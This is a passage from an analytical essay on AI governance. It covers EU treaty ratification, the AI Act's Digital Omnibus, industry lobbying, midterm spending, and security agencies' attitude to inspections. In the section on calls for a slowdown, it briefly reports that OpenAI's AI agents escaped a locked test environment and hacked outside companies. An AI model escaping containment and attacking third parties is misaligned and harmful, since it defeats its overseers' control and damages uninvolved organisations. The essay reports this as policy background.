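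The governments also want the Union to have 27 votes at those meetings. The parties will set the voting rules by consensus, so any party could block this. If the Union fails to get the votes, the Council wants the Commission to propose that member states join the treaty alongside it. Blocking the votes could therefore add 27 European parties to the treaty.

The Council told the Commission to "refrain from discussing or taking any position" on national security. The Convention does not require its parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defence altogether. So the French or German intelligence services have no new duties under it, although the older European Convention on Human Rights still binds them. The Council also avoided setting a precedent for future AI agreements. It wrote that the division of powers would depend on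 the features of each text, so governments could still insist on mixed ratification of a stricter agreement.

The Union deposited its ratification of the treaty in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October, the Dutch Treaty Database listed no other ratification among the 21 signatories. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and enters into force about three months after that requirement is met.

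The EU's decision to join alone has made that threshold harder to reach. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. All 27 EU countries are members, but none plans to ratify separately. The three must therefore come from the 19 other members, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Fifteen of the 19 have signed.

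### When Parliament and a region refused

Parliament's easy approval of the Convention might suggest that its consent is a formality. Two earlier votes show otherwise.

On 30 November 2009, the day before the Lisbon Treaty took effect, the Council approved the signing of an interim agreement that gave US Treasury investigators access to data from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. Many members of the European Parliament (MEPs) resented the timing and thought the safeguards for Europeans' data too weak. Senior American officials, including Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, lobbied for the agreement, but Parliament rejected it in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. Five months later it approved a revised version, under which Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request before SWIFT hands over any data. Parliament's veto led to better supervision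 of the programme, but the bulk transfers that had worried MEPs continued.

The Union negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) with the United States, Japan and others, largely in secret, to strengthen the enforcement of copyright and trademarks. The Union and 22 member states signed it in January 2012. Large protests followed, first in Poland and then across Europe, because many people feared it would lead to internet surveillance. In July Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, and it never entered into force anywhere.

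Mixed agreements can be delayed before Parliament votes. In October 2016 the Union was ready to sign CETA, a trade agreement with Canada. Belgium's federal government could not sign without the consent of the country's regions, and the parliament of Wallonia, a French-speaking region of about 3.6 million people, refused. Walloon politicians objected mainly to the special courts in which foreign investors could sue governments, but they also worried about farmers. Canada's prime minister postponed a trip to Brussels. Wallonia gave way after about two weeks, in return for a statement clarifying the text and a promise that Belgium would ask the Court of Justice to review the investor courts. The Court approved them in 2019. Most of CETA has applied provisionally since 2017, though several national parliaments had not ratified it eight years after the signing.

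Parliament consents to the great majority of agreements, but it has more influence than the few refusals suggest, because negotiators who remember the SWIFT rejection will try to satisfy MEPs in advance. An agreement that sent European incident reports to American or Chinese agencies would invite similar objections, especially if the reports contained personal data. The Commission would be safer negotiating data safeguards first than adding them after a defeat.

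### Whether the AI Act widens or narrows the Union's room

The AI Act limits what the Commission can offer. The Commission cannot credibly promise Washington that American developers will face lighter rules than the Act imposes, because Parliament and the Council would have to change the law. EU officials have used this constraint in trade talks to argue that the rules are not negotiable. The Act also makes the Commission less interested in any treaty that falls short of it, as the dispute over private companies showed.

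This limit is more political than legal. Under *Title V International Agreements*, the part of the EU treaty that contains Article 218, agreements the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states. The Court of Justice gives these agreements priority over ordinary EU legislation, so one could override part of the AI Act. But the Council and Parliament would have to approve the agreement, just as they would have to approve an amendment to the Act.

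In another respect, the Act gives the Union more room to negotiate. Its common rules gave the Union exclusive competence over the Framework Convention, which removed the need for 27 national ratifications and any chance of a Walloon veto. They also make some promises easy to keep, much as New York's reporting law does for American developers. On balance, the Act probably helps with agreements that resemble it, such as common testing or reporting rules. It helps less with a cap on computing power or a pause in development, which it does not contain. Such terms would need new EU law, and governments could more easily argue that they touched national security.

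### The Digital Omnibus

The Act is also easier to change than its defenders implied. The Commission proposed amending it on 19 November 2025 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a wider drive to simplify EU law, and the amendments had passed by July 2026.

The main change delays strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to select job applicants or assist the police. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission is to write equivalent safety requirements under a separate law. The amendments also softened companies' duty to ensure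 that their staff understand AI.

Legislators tightened parts of the Act. They banned AI tools that create images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. They also halved a proposed grace period for marking AI-generated content. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for an agreement on frontier AI, became enforceable on schedule, on 2 August, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

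#### Who wanted the changes

Sweden and Czechia had argued for a delay for months before the Commission made its proposal, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. Germany joined them, and the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, backed a one-year delay at a conference in Berlin the day before the proposal. Those four countries have about 38 percent of the Union's population, enough for a blocking minority in the Council, which requires at least four countries with more than 35 percent. They could therefore also block an AI treaty they thought too costly for their industries.

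Parliament supported a delay from the start. It adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Talks with the Council stalled in April after 12 hours, over how the Act should overlap with existing product laws (Bracy, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*). The two sides reached an agreement on 7 May. If they had not, the original rules would have begun to apply in August without the technical standards that companies needed to follow them, an outcome that few on either side wanted.

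By the final vote on 16 June, support had fallen to 423, with 57 against and 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, describes opposing complaints about the text. The right-wing ECR group abstained because it thought the text did too little to simplify the rules. The liberal Renew group and two groups further to the right, the Patriots and ESN, also wanted more simplification, and the Patriots tried unsuccessfully to have the deal rejected. The Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the Act, although they welcomed the ban on "nudification" tools. The issue was heterogeneous in Putnam's terms, and a text in the middle passed because its critics disagreed about whether it should simplify the rules more or less.

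Opinion outside Parliament divided along similar lines. According to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026), industry found the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a legal critique, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gained time. If that is right, the Act will constrain the Union's negotiators in 2028 much as it would have in 2026.

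#### American pressure and European worries

Some Europeans saw the Omnibus as giving in to American pressure. The Greens and the Left told Parliament that the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Vice-President J.D. Vance had attacked European AI rules in Paris in February 2025, and in August Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose technology rules hurt American companies. *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) reported that an unnamed senior EU official told the Financial Times in November that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on possible changes to the Act. This is the best direct evidence of American influence, but it shows only that the two sides discussed the Act, not that the discussions changed the proposal.

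The timing favours a domestic explanation. In October 2024, before Trump's re-election, EU leaders called for action on two reports by former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, about Europe's weak competitiveness. On 8 November, three days after the election, they promised a "simplification revolution". The Commission has since proposed ten simplification packages, covering areas including farming, chemicals and defence as well as AI.

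The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the changes. These official reasons are weak evidence of motive, because a legislature would be unlikely to record that a tariff threat had persuaded it. But the standards were late, and dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year halt.

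A better test is to compare what changed with what Washington wanted. American officials had complained most about the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulate large online platforms. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* points out that the Omnibus changed neither. The day before the Omnibus was released, the Commission opened three investigations of cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. Within the AI Act, the rules on general-purpose models affect American developers most, and legislators did not change the timetable for those rules. They delayed the high-risk rules, which also cover AI inside manufactured products, where Europe has many producers. American companies also benefit from that delay, so the test does not rule out some American influence.

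In September 2025 the Commission rebuffed calls for a pause, and a Commission official said the Omnibus should "help EU companies", according to Euronews (2025). Two months later the Commission proposed a delay. American pressure may have contributed to the change, as may the French and German governments, whose votes the Commission needed. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, named American pressure as one cause among others in *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement*.

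Some delay would probably have passed without Trump, because the standards were missing and a large majority in Parliament wanted one. American pressure more plausibly affected how soon the Commission gave way and how far it went. This resembles Bonn in 1978, where foreign demands succeeded when people inside each government already wanted the same thing, though here the Europeans who wanted the change were a majority. The Omnibus did not earn the Union much goodwill. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 Washington had revived its trade pressure and was accusing Brussels of helping China to evade tariffs.

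## Technology companies and national negotiating positions

The European companies that wanted the AI Act delayed may have had very little influence on the outcome, since several governments and most of Parliament also wanted a delay. A company's influence is similarly uncertain whenever it and its government want the same thing, as they often do in AI.

### How a company changes a win-set

Political spending is the most visible way for a company to affect what its government can accept. It can help elect the legislators who will vote on an agreement, or make sitting legislators afraid to oppose a donor.

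Companies also know things that officials don't. Negotiators usually have to ask developers whether a testing rule is feasible, or whether a Chinese laboratory copied an American model. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, writes that US authorities "accepted and amplified" industry reports that Chinese developers were stealing models. Such reports may be right, but the companies making them would also gain if Washington banned their Chinese competitors.

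A company can threaten to leave a country or withhold its cooperation, but a government can replace one unwilling supplier more easily than a whole industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Anthropic held to its refusal to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

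Finally, officials sometimes let companies help write the text. In late July 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the White House's voluntary testing framework and sent in edits, according to a Politico report that Gioino cites. A week later, the administration announced that it had finished the framework but did not disclose the contents.

Most company lobbying on AI concerns domestic rules, but some concerns what the government should offer or demand in international negotiations. A company may want different things from each. A developer that opposes testing rules at home might accept them in a treaty that also bound its Chinese rivals. Another might welcome American auditors but oppose a treaty that admitted foreign inspectors.

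### The chemical and biological weapons treaties

American chemical producers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and allows international inspections of commercial factories, including their own, some at short notice. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented most large American producers, advised the negotiators for years, and the industry took part in trial inspections. The industry also helped design rules that let companies protect trade secrets during inspections. In April 1997 the Senate consented to the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds, and the United States ratified it.

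The chemical producers had a commercial reason to support the treaty, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. Their trade association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join. That was only about 1 percent of the industry's exports, but joining required little of the companies because none of them sold nerve gas and most of the affected plants only had to file paperwork. Supporting the treaty also improved the reputation of an industry that many people associated with the 1984 Bhopal disaster.

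The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and from 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added visits to laboratories and factories. American drug and biotechnology companies opposed routine visits. An inspector who took a sample from a fermenter might carry away a strain that had taken years of research to develop. Equipment for making vaccines is much like equipment for making a biological weapon, so a visit could raise suspicions that an innocent company would struggle to dispel. The companies would lose few if any sales by staying outside the protocol. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft, citing risks to confidential business information and to national security.

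The companies' objections were only one reason for the administration's refusal. The administration also doubted that the visits would catch cheats and wanted to protect its own biodefence work, so it might well have refused without any lobbying. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton also had their own reasons for wanting the chemical treaty.

Still, the comparison suggests some conditions for an industry to support an agreement. Staying out of the agreement must cost the industry sales, and inspectors must be able to work without learning its secrets. It also helps if companies join the drafting early enough to secure that protection. It probably also helps if the ban covers something the industry does not sell, but this cannot explain the difference between the two cases, because drug companies did not sell biological weapons either. Two cases are too few to show which condition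 matters most.

An agreement between the United States and China would meet few of these conditions for American AI developers. MacCarthy notes that China has not approved American models for use there and that the American companies officially exclude Chinese users. They would therefore lose no Chinese sales by staying outside an agreement. Their secrets also resemble a drug company's strains more than a chemical plant's pipes. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes model weights and training infrastructure as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states, so developers would be alarmed if a foreign inspector had access to them.

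AI developers should find it much easier to support reporting of incidents, such as a model escaping control, than a cap on capability, which would restrict the products they sell. Negotiators could give developers the commercial incentive they lack to support an agreement by following the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. An AI agreement could similarly restrict sales of chips or AI services to companies in non-member countries.

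### Nvidia and chip controls

Nvidia has lobbied against export controls, which negotiators might offer as a concession. When the US government blocked exports of the company's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, argued, including to Trump in person, that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The administration reversed the ban in July.

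Later that year Nvidia opposed the Senate provision that would have given American buyers first refusal on chips. A spokesperson told Roll Call that the provision tried to "solve a problem that does not exist". Microsoft and Amazon, which buy such chips in huge quantities and would have gained priority, supported it. Each company's position closely followed from whether it sold or bought chips. Congress left the provision out of the final defence bill.

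Nvidia does better if Washington lets it sell chips to China unconditionally than if it has to wait for a deal that exchanges them for Chinese safety commitments, because a deal might fail and would probably come with conditions. Once the United States releases chips without a deal, its negotiators can no longer offer them as a side payment. Nvidia's success in 2025 may therefore have made an agreement with China slightly harder to reach, even though the company supports more trade with China.

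### European companies and foundation models, 2023

European developers were much smaller than Nvidia but found powerful allies. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to include binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. In June more than 150 European executives, including some from Siemens and Renault, warned in an open letter that the draft would harm Europe's competitiveness. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, and the German developer Aleph Alpha also objected. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and held shares in it.

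In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act came close to collapse. The three governments lost on the main point, because the deal reached in December put binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But the rules were lighter for open-source models, and few if any European models had reached that threshold.

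The following February, weeks after all the member states approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some MEPs were angry, because the argument for sparing Mistral had been that Europe needed an independent alternative to American companies. In 2025 Mistral signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and also joined the request for a two-year halt.

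France had backed an earlier text that would have covered general-purpose AI, but it changed its position after Mistral appeared. Mistral's lobbying may have persuaded the government, or the government may have wanted to protect a promising French developer without being asked. Political scientists call the second kind of influence structural power, meaning that officials protect a business because they want the jobs and technology it brings, whether or not it lobbies. The effect on the French win-set would be the same either way, but a rule against lobbying would make a difference only if lobbying was the cause.

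### Money in the 2026 midterms

In the United States, the companies' disagreements extended to elections. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported that AI super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which used a different tracker, put the total at $72.3 million. Of that, $44.4 million came from committees that wanted stricter rules or less industry power, and $27.9 million came from those that wanted lighter regulation. The first group spent more largely because Anthropic funded many of its committees.

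| Network | Main funders | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Lost three of four close races; won safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its parent nonprofit | Stronger safeguards | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
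| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make AI-industry money a liability for candidates | All 10 candidates they opposed lost |

The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future may therefore have helped defeat Bores without changing how the seat's holder votes on AI.

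After that the network grew cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. Leading the Future's largest investment in a competitive November race may even have hurt its candidate. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, but her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. That month *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described the industry's leaders as a growing political liability in Washington. An AI treaty could therefore lose votes because a company endorsed it, however well the company understood the text.

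The networks fought mainly over domestic rules. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the money linked to OpenAI and Andreessen's firm was meant to block state AI laws and punish their sponsors. Public First, however, gave about $270,000 to help Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a sponsor of one of the chip bills, and Anthropic favours tight chip controls. But cryptocurrency committees spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, so Public First can take very little credit for his victory.

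### The calls for a slowdown

Through the second half of 2026, the people building frontier AI asked governments with increasing urgency to help slow its development. The requests followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its model training and that Altman began to talk about pacing development. A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

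| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of frontier AI companies | 28 July | US support for an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 12 September | Outside evaluators inside companies; governments and industry to manage the pace; coordination with China on safety while keeping chip controls |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 30 November | A law requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators; a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next; power to block training or release |
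| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | 30 November | Shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with safeguards proven before each new threshold |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 30 November | A global pact, proposed by the British prime minister Andy Burnham, to keep humans in control of AI |

The employees' letter was more modest than some of the coverage implied. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted tools to slow development if that ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, in a statement that places the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

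Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September proposals on the day he published them. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found that no new law had followed by early December. Amodei wanted a law because he thought only a legal mandate could make every company comply.

Most of these requests concern American law, but the employees, Hassabis and Amodei (in his September essay) also make international requests. Amodei's would narrow what American negotiators could offer, because he wants talks with China but would keep the chip controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he applauds the new incident channel but rejects stopping or pausing development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

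#### Interest or belief

A company that fears AI and a company that wants an easier race would both ask for a rule that binds everyone, because neither wants to slow down alone, so the requests alone cannot show a company's motive. Sacrifices a company makes before any rule exists are better evidence. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic had recently pushed back its releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. OpenAI's pause in July was also a sacrifice. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed and had a market position to defend.

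Sceptics also have evidence. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay that sale. He also objects that bank examiners, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November plan partly meets this objection by letting the government block training.

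A desire to protect Anthropic's lead cannot explain why its competitors agreed. They might have hoped to catch up during a slowdown, but self-interest is hard to disprove as an explanation if it can account for support from both the leader and its pursuers. The details of a proposal are more informative. Embedded evaluators and audits carry fixed costs that a large company can easily absorb. The wait of 60 to 90 days would probably set back the fastest developer most, and in 2026 that was arguably Anthropic. So Amodei's plan contains at least one provision that a purely self-interested leader would have left out. His support for chip controls is consistent with self-interest, because the controls hold back Chinese rivals, and also with his stated fear of authoritarian states.

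Brockman's position is harder to determine. He and Anna Brockman were among the largest donors to the network that fought for light regulation, but in November he co-signed OpenAI's essay calling for limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind after the summer's incidents. He may also see no contradiction, because one can oppose fifty sets of state rules and still want a national or global limit on the most dangerous systems. His next donations will be better evidence than the essay. OpenAI's earlier blueprint for federal rules is also weak evidence, because a company risks little by endorsing rules that nobody can yet enforce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint's main obligations depended on steps the company had not spelled out.

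The motives of companies that wanted fewer limits were also unclear. In July, another open letter defended the tradition of building freely on existing technology (Willison, 2026). Anthropic did not sign the letter and replied that it had never sought a ban on open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on rivals who copy a model by training on its outputs. Such a crackdown would protect both national security and Anthropic's revenue.

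#### "Regulatory capture" and the antitrust suit

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry controls its own regulator, but Sacks meant that large laboratories could afford to comply with the rules and start-ups could not, and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

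The objection is sound for fixed costs, but lawmakers could largely meet it by exempting small developers, as New York does. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. If a treaty also exempted these models, China could object that the exemption left a gap on the American side, and American critics could say the same of China's many open models.

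On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services challenged the slowdown by suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their argument that the leaders' statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement that would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs cite the employees' July letter as an early sign of coordination. Public praise for a rival's essay falls some way short of a binding agreement, and the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies had made one.

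The suit gives companies that want to slow down together another reason to support legislation or a treaty, which is legally safer than a private arrangement. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American antitrust law generally protects such requests, even when companies make them together. Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and wanted the government to mediate talks among the laboratories or at least permit them.

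### Telling influence from agreement

Campaign spending is an especially poor measure of influence. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 percent, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). In competitive races, the cryptocurrency and AI industries together spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). The Democratic wave partly explains these results, since it also helped the Democrats Public First backed and hurt the Republicans it backed.

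A political committee may have influence even if its candidates lose. A legislator may drop a bill because a committee might spend against it, and election results would not show this influence. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million.

To separate influence from agreement, an analyst needs to know what the government wanted before the company approached it. The July 2026 testing framework would be a good case to study if the White House released its draft, the companies' edits and the final text. A change would be strong evidence of influence if officials had earlier resisted it and made it only after a company asked. The edits would be weak evidence if the draft already contained what the companies wanted. To study the influence of election spending, the analyst could compare how similar legislators voted on AI before and after a committee spent money in some of their districts.

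Nvidia offers the best evidence so far because it and the government began on opposite sides. The administration banned the H20, Huang lobbied, and the administration reversed itself. But Trump had other reasons to reverse the ban, including a trade truce with China, and his administration soon took a share of the revenue. If Nvidia's influence had been holding back the chip bills, they should have moved faster once Huang's resignation in November 2026 weakened it. They did advance within weeks, but the spy allegations behind the resignation would have hardened Congress against chip sales even if Nvidia had never lobbied.

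## Defence and intelligence agencies and the inspection of AI systems

American AI developers would not want a foreign inspector near their model weights, and neither would the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications for the US government. The NSA cannot spend money on elections as AI companies do, but it has influence over any agreement that needs verification, because a president who wants to know whether an inspection would reveal too much has to ask the people who keep the secrets.

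### Legal and practical vetoes

The political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. A constitution creates some veto players, such as the US Senate for treaties, and party politics creates others, such as a coalition partner that can bring down a government. Adding a veto player can shrink a win-set but never enlarge it, and makes no difference if the new player would accept everything the others accept. Ten agencies that want exactly what the Pentagon wants obstruct a deal no more than the Pentagon does alone, so the number of agencies is a poor guide to how hard a deal will be.

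No American law gives the NSA or the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, a vote on an international agreement, but they have a veto in practice. An agency can decline to lend the engineers who could design a workable inspection, or classify the evidence that a deal's supporters need. Officers can tell a Senate committee that a treaty is dangerous. This is weaker than a legal veto, because a president can overrule an agency or offer it something in return for its consent. If a deal goes ahead despite an agency's objections, the agency did not have a veto over it.

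### Why agencies might block inspections

The argument that security agencies will stop a strict AI agreement has four premises:

1. Checking whether a country keeps the agreement requires that country to disclose something.
2. The disclosure exposes military or intelligence advantages.
3. Defence and intelligence agencies bear that loss.
4. Leaders need those agencies' support.

If all four hold, an agreement can fail even when both leaders want it.

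Two rivals could save money by agreeing not to arm, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement is possible only if each country can allow enough transparency to reveal any cheating, but not so much that its rival could exploit what it learns.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors had to investigate the security services that hid Iraq's weapons records and also protected Saddam Hussein. Information from the inspections reportedly helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in 1998. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct the inspectors whether or not it still had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between transparency and security in the great powers' arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War. The three cases account for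 almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

Coe and Vaynman treat each country as a single actor. Inside a government, an agency's M may be lower than the country's, because the agency bears the whole loss when a secret is exposed but gets only part of the benefit of safer AI. If N falls between the two values, an agreement that would benefit the country fails at home. The president will have trouble recognising this, because the agency also supplies the estimate of how much damage an inspection would do.

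#### Testing the premises

How much disclosure an agreement needs depends on what it limits. Satellites can photograph large data centres, so a limit on building them would require little cooperation. A limit on training would require more, because satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside a data centre are training a forbidden model.

The case that disclosure is dangerous is especially strong for AI, and Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that outsiders can watch, whereas civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often work identically. Monitoring one would expose the other, which they call an arms control "dead zone". Hacking is a clear example. Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA was testing Anthropic's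 Mythos by May 2026. Testers of a model that finds software flaws learn where the flaws are, and an intelligence agency may want to keep some of them secret for its own spying. A Chinese inspector who watched the test would learn them too. A notice that a model had escaped on a certain date would reveal much less.

Agencies would bear only part of the loss from inspections. Companies would lose commercial secrets, and intelligence agencies would gain whatever American inspectors learned in China. But the agencies may still judge the exchange a bad one. In 1987 the United States pressed the Soviet Union to accept very intrusive inspections under a treaty on nuclear missiles. Once Moscow seemed willing, American officials began to think about Soviet inspectors at their own sensitive sites, and the United States retreated from its proposal.

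Leaders differ in how much they need the agencies. In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons although the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some capability. Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the NSA within months of returning to office, so hostile testimony may worry him less than it worried earlier presidents. He would still need the agencies' engineers to make an inspection work. Xi has purged many senior officers and faces no hearings, but he also depends on his security services to tell him what foreigners might learn.

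### Nuclear test bans, 1963 to 1980

President John F. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspections as spying, offered at most three. In 1963 the negotiators avoided the dispute by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's borders.

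The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty involved no inspectors, but the Joint Chiefs still made their support conditional on four safeguards: an active programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better means of detecting Soviet and Chinese tests. Kennedy agreed. General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force, told senators that he would probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already signed it. The Senate consented by 80 votes to 19.

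The safeguards were a side payment to officers who could not vote on the treaty but could influence the vote through their testimony. They were also expensive. The United States conducted about twice as many nuclear tests after the treaty as before it, nearly all of them underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

In 1977 President Jimmy Carter opened talks with the Soviet Union and Britain on a ban on nuclear tests, including underground ones. The Soviet government accepted in principle monitoring that it had resisted when Kennedy was president, including seismic stations on Soviet soil and inspections by invitation. Resistance then grew in Washington. The Joint Chiefs and the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories argued that without tests nobody could be sure that ageing warheads would work, and they doubted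 that monitors would catch very small explosions. Energy Secretary James Schlesinger, who shared their doubts, took the two directors to see Carter in June 1978. That year the administration cut the proposed length of the ban from indefinite to five years and then to three.

Other weapons scientists disagreed. Norris Bradbury, a former director of Los Alamos, and two colleagues wrote to Carter that the laboratories could keep warheads reliable without nuclear tests. Carter could not easily judge between them. The agencies were only one reason the talks lapsed in 1980. Carter had also put another arms treaty first, Britain objected to the number of seismic stations proposed for its territory, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had destroyed Senate support for any deal with Moscow.

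The laboratories' main objection in 1978 was to the ban itself. Better inspections would have answered the worry about small explosions but not the one about ageing warheads. President Bill Clinton later addressed the worry about warheads by funding a large programme of simulations and experiments. The laboratory directors accepted a complete ban, though the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. An AI agreement may face the same difficulty, because officers who want to build the systems that a treaty would forbid will still object to it even if the inspection method is perfect.

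### The American agencies in 2026

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the NSA a formal role in judging AI models. The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a secret benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily submit these models for a review of up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

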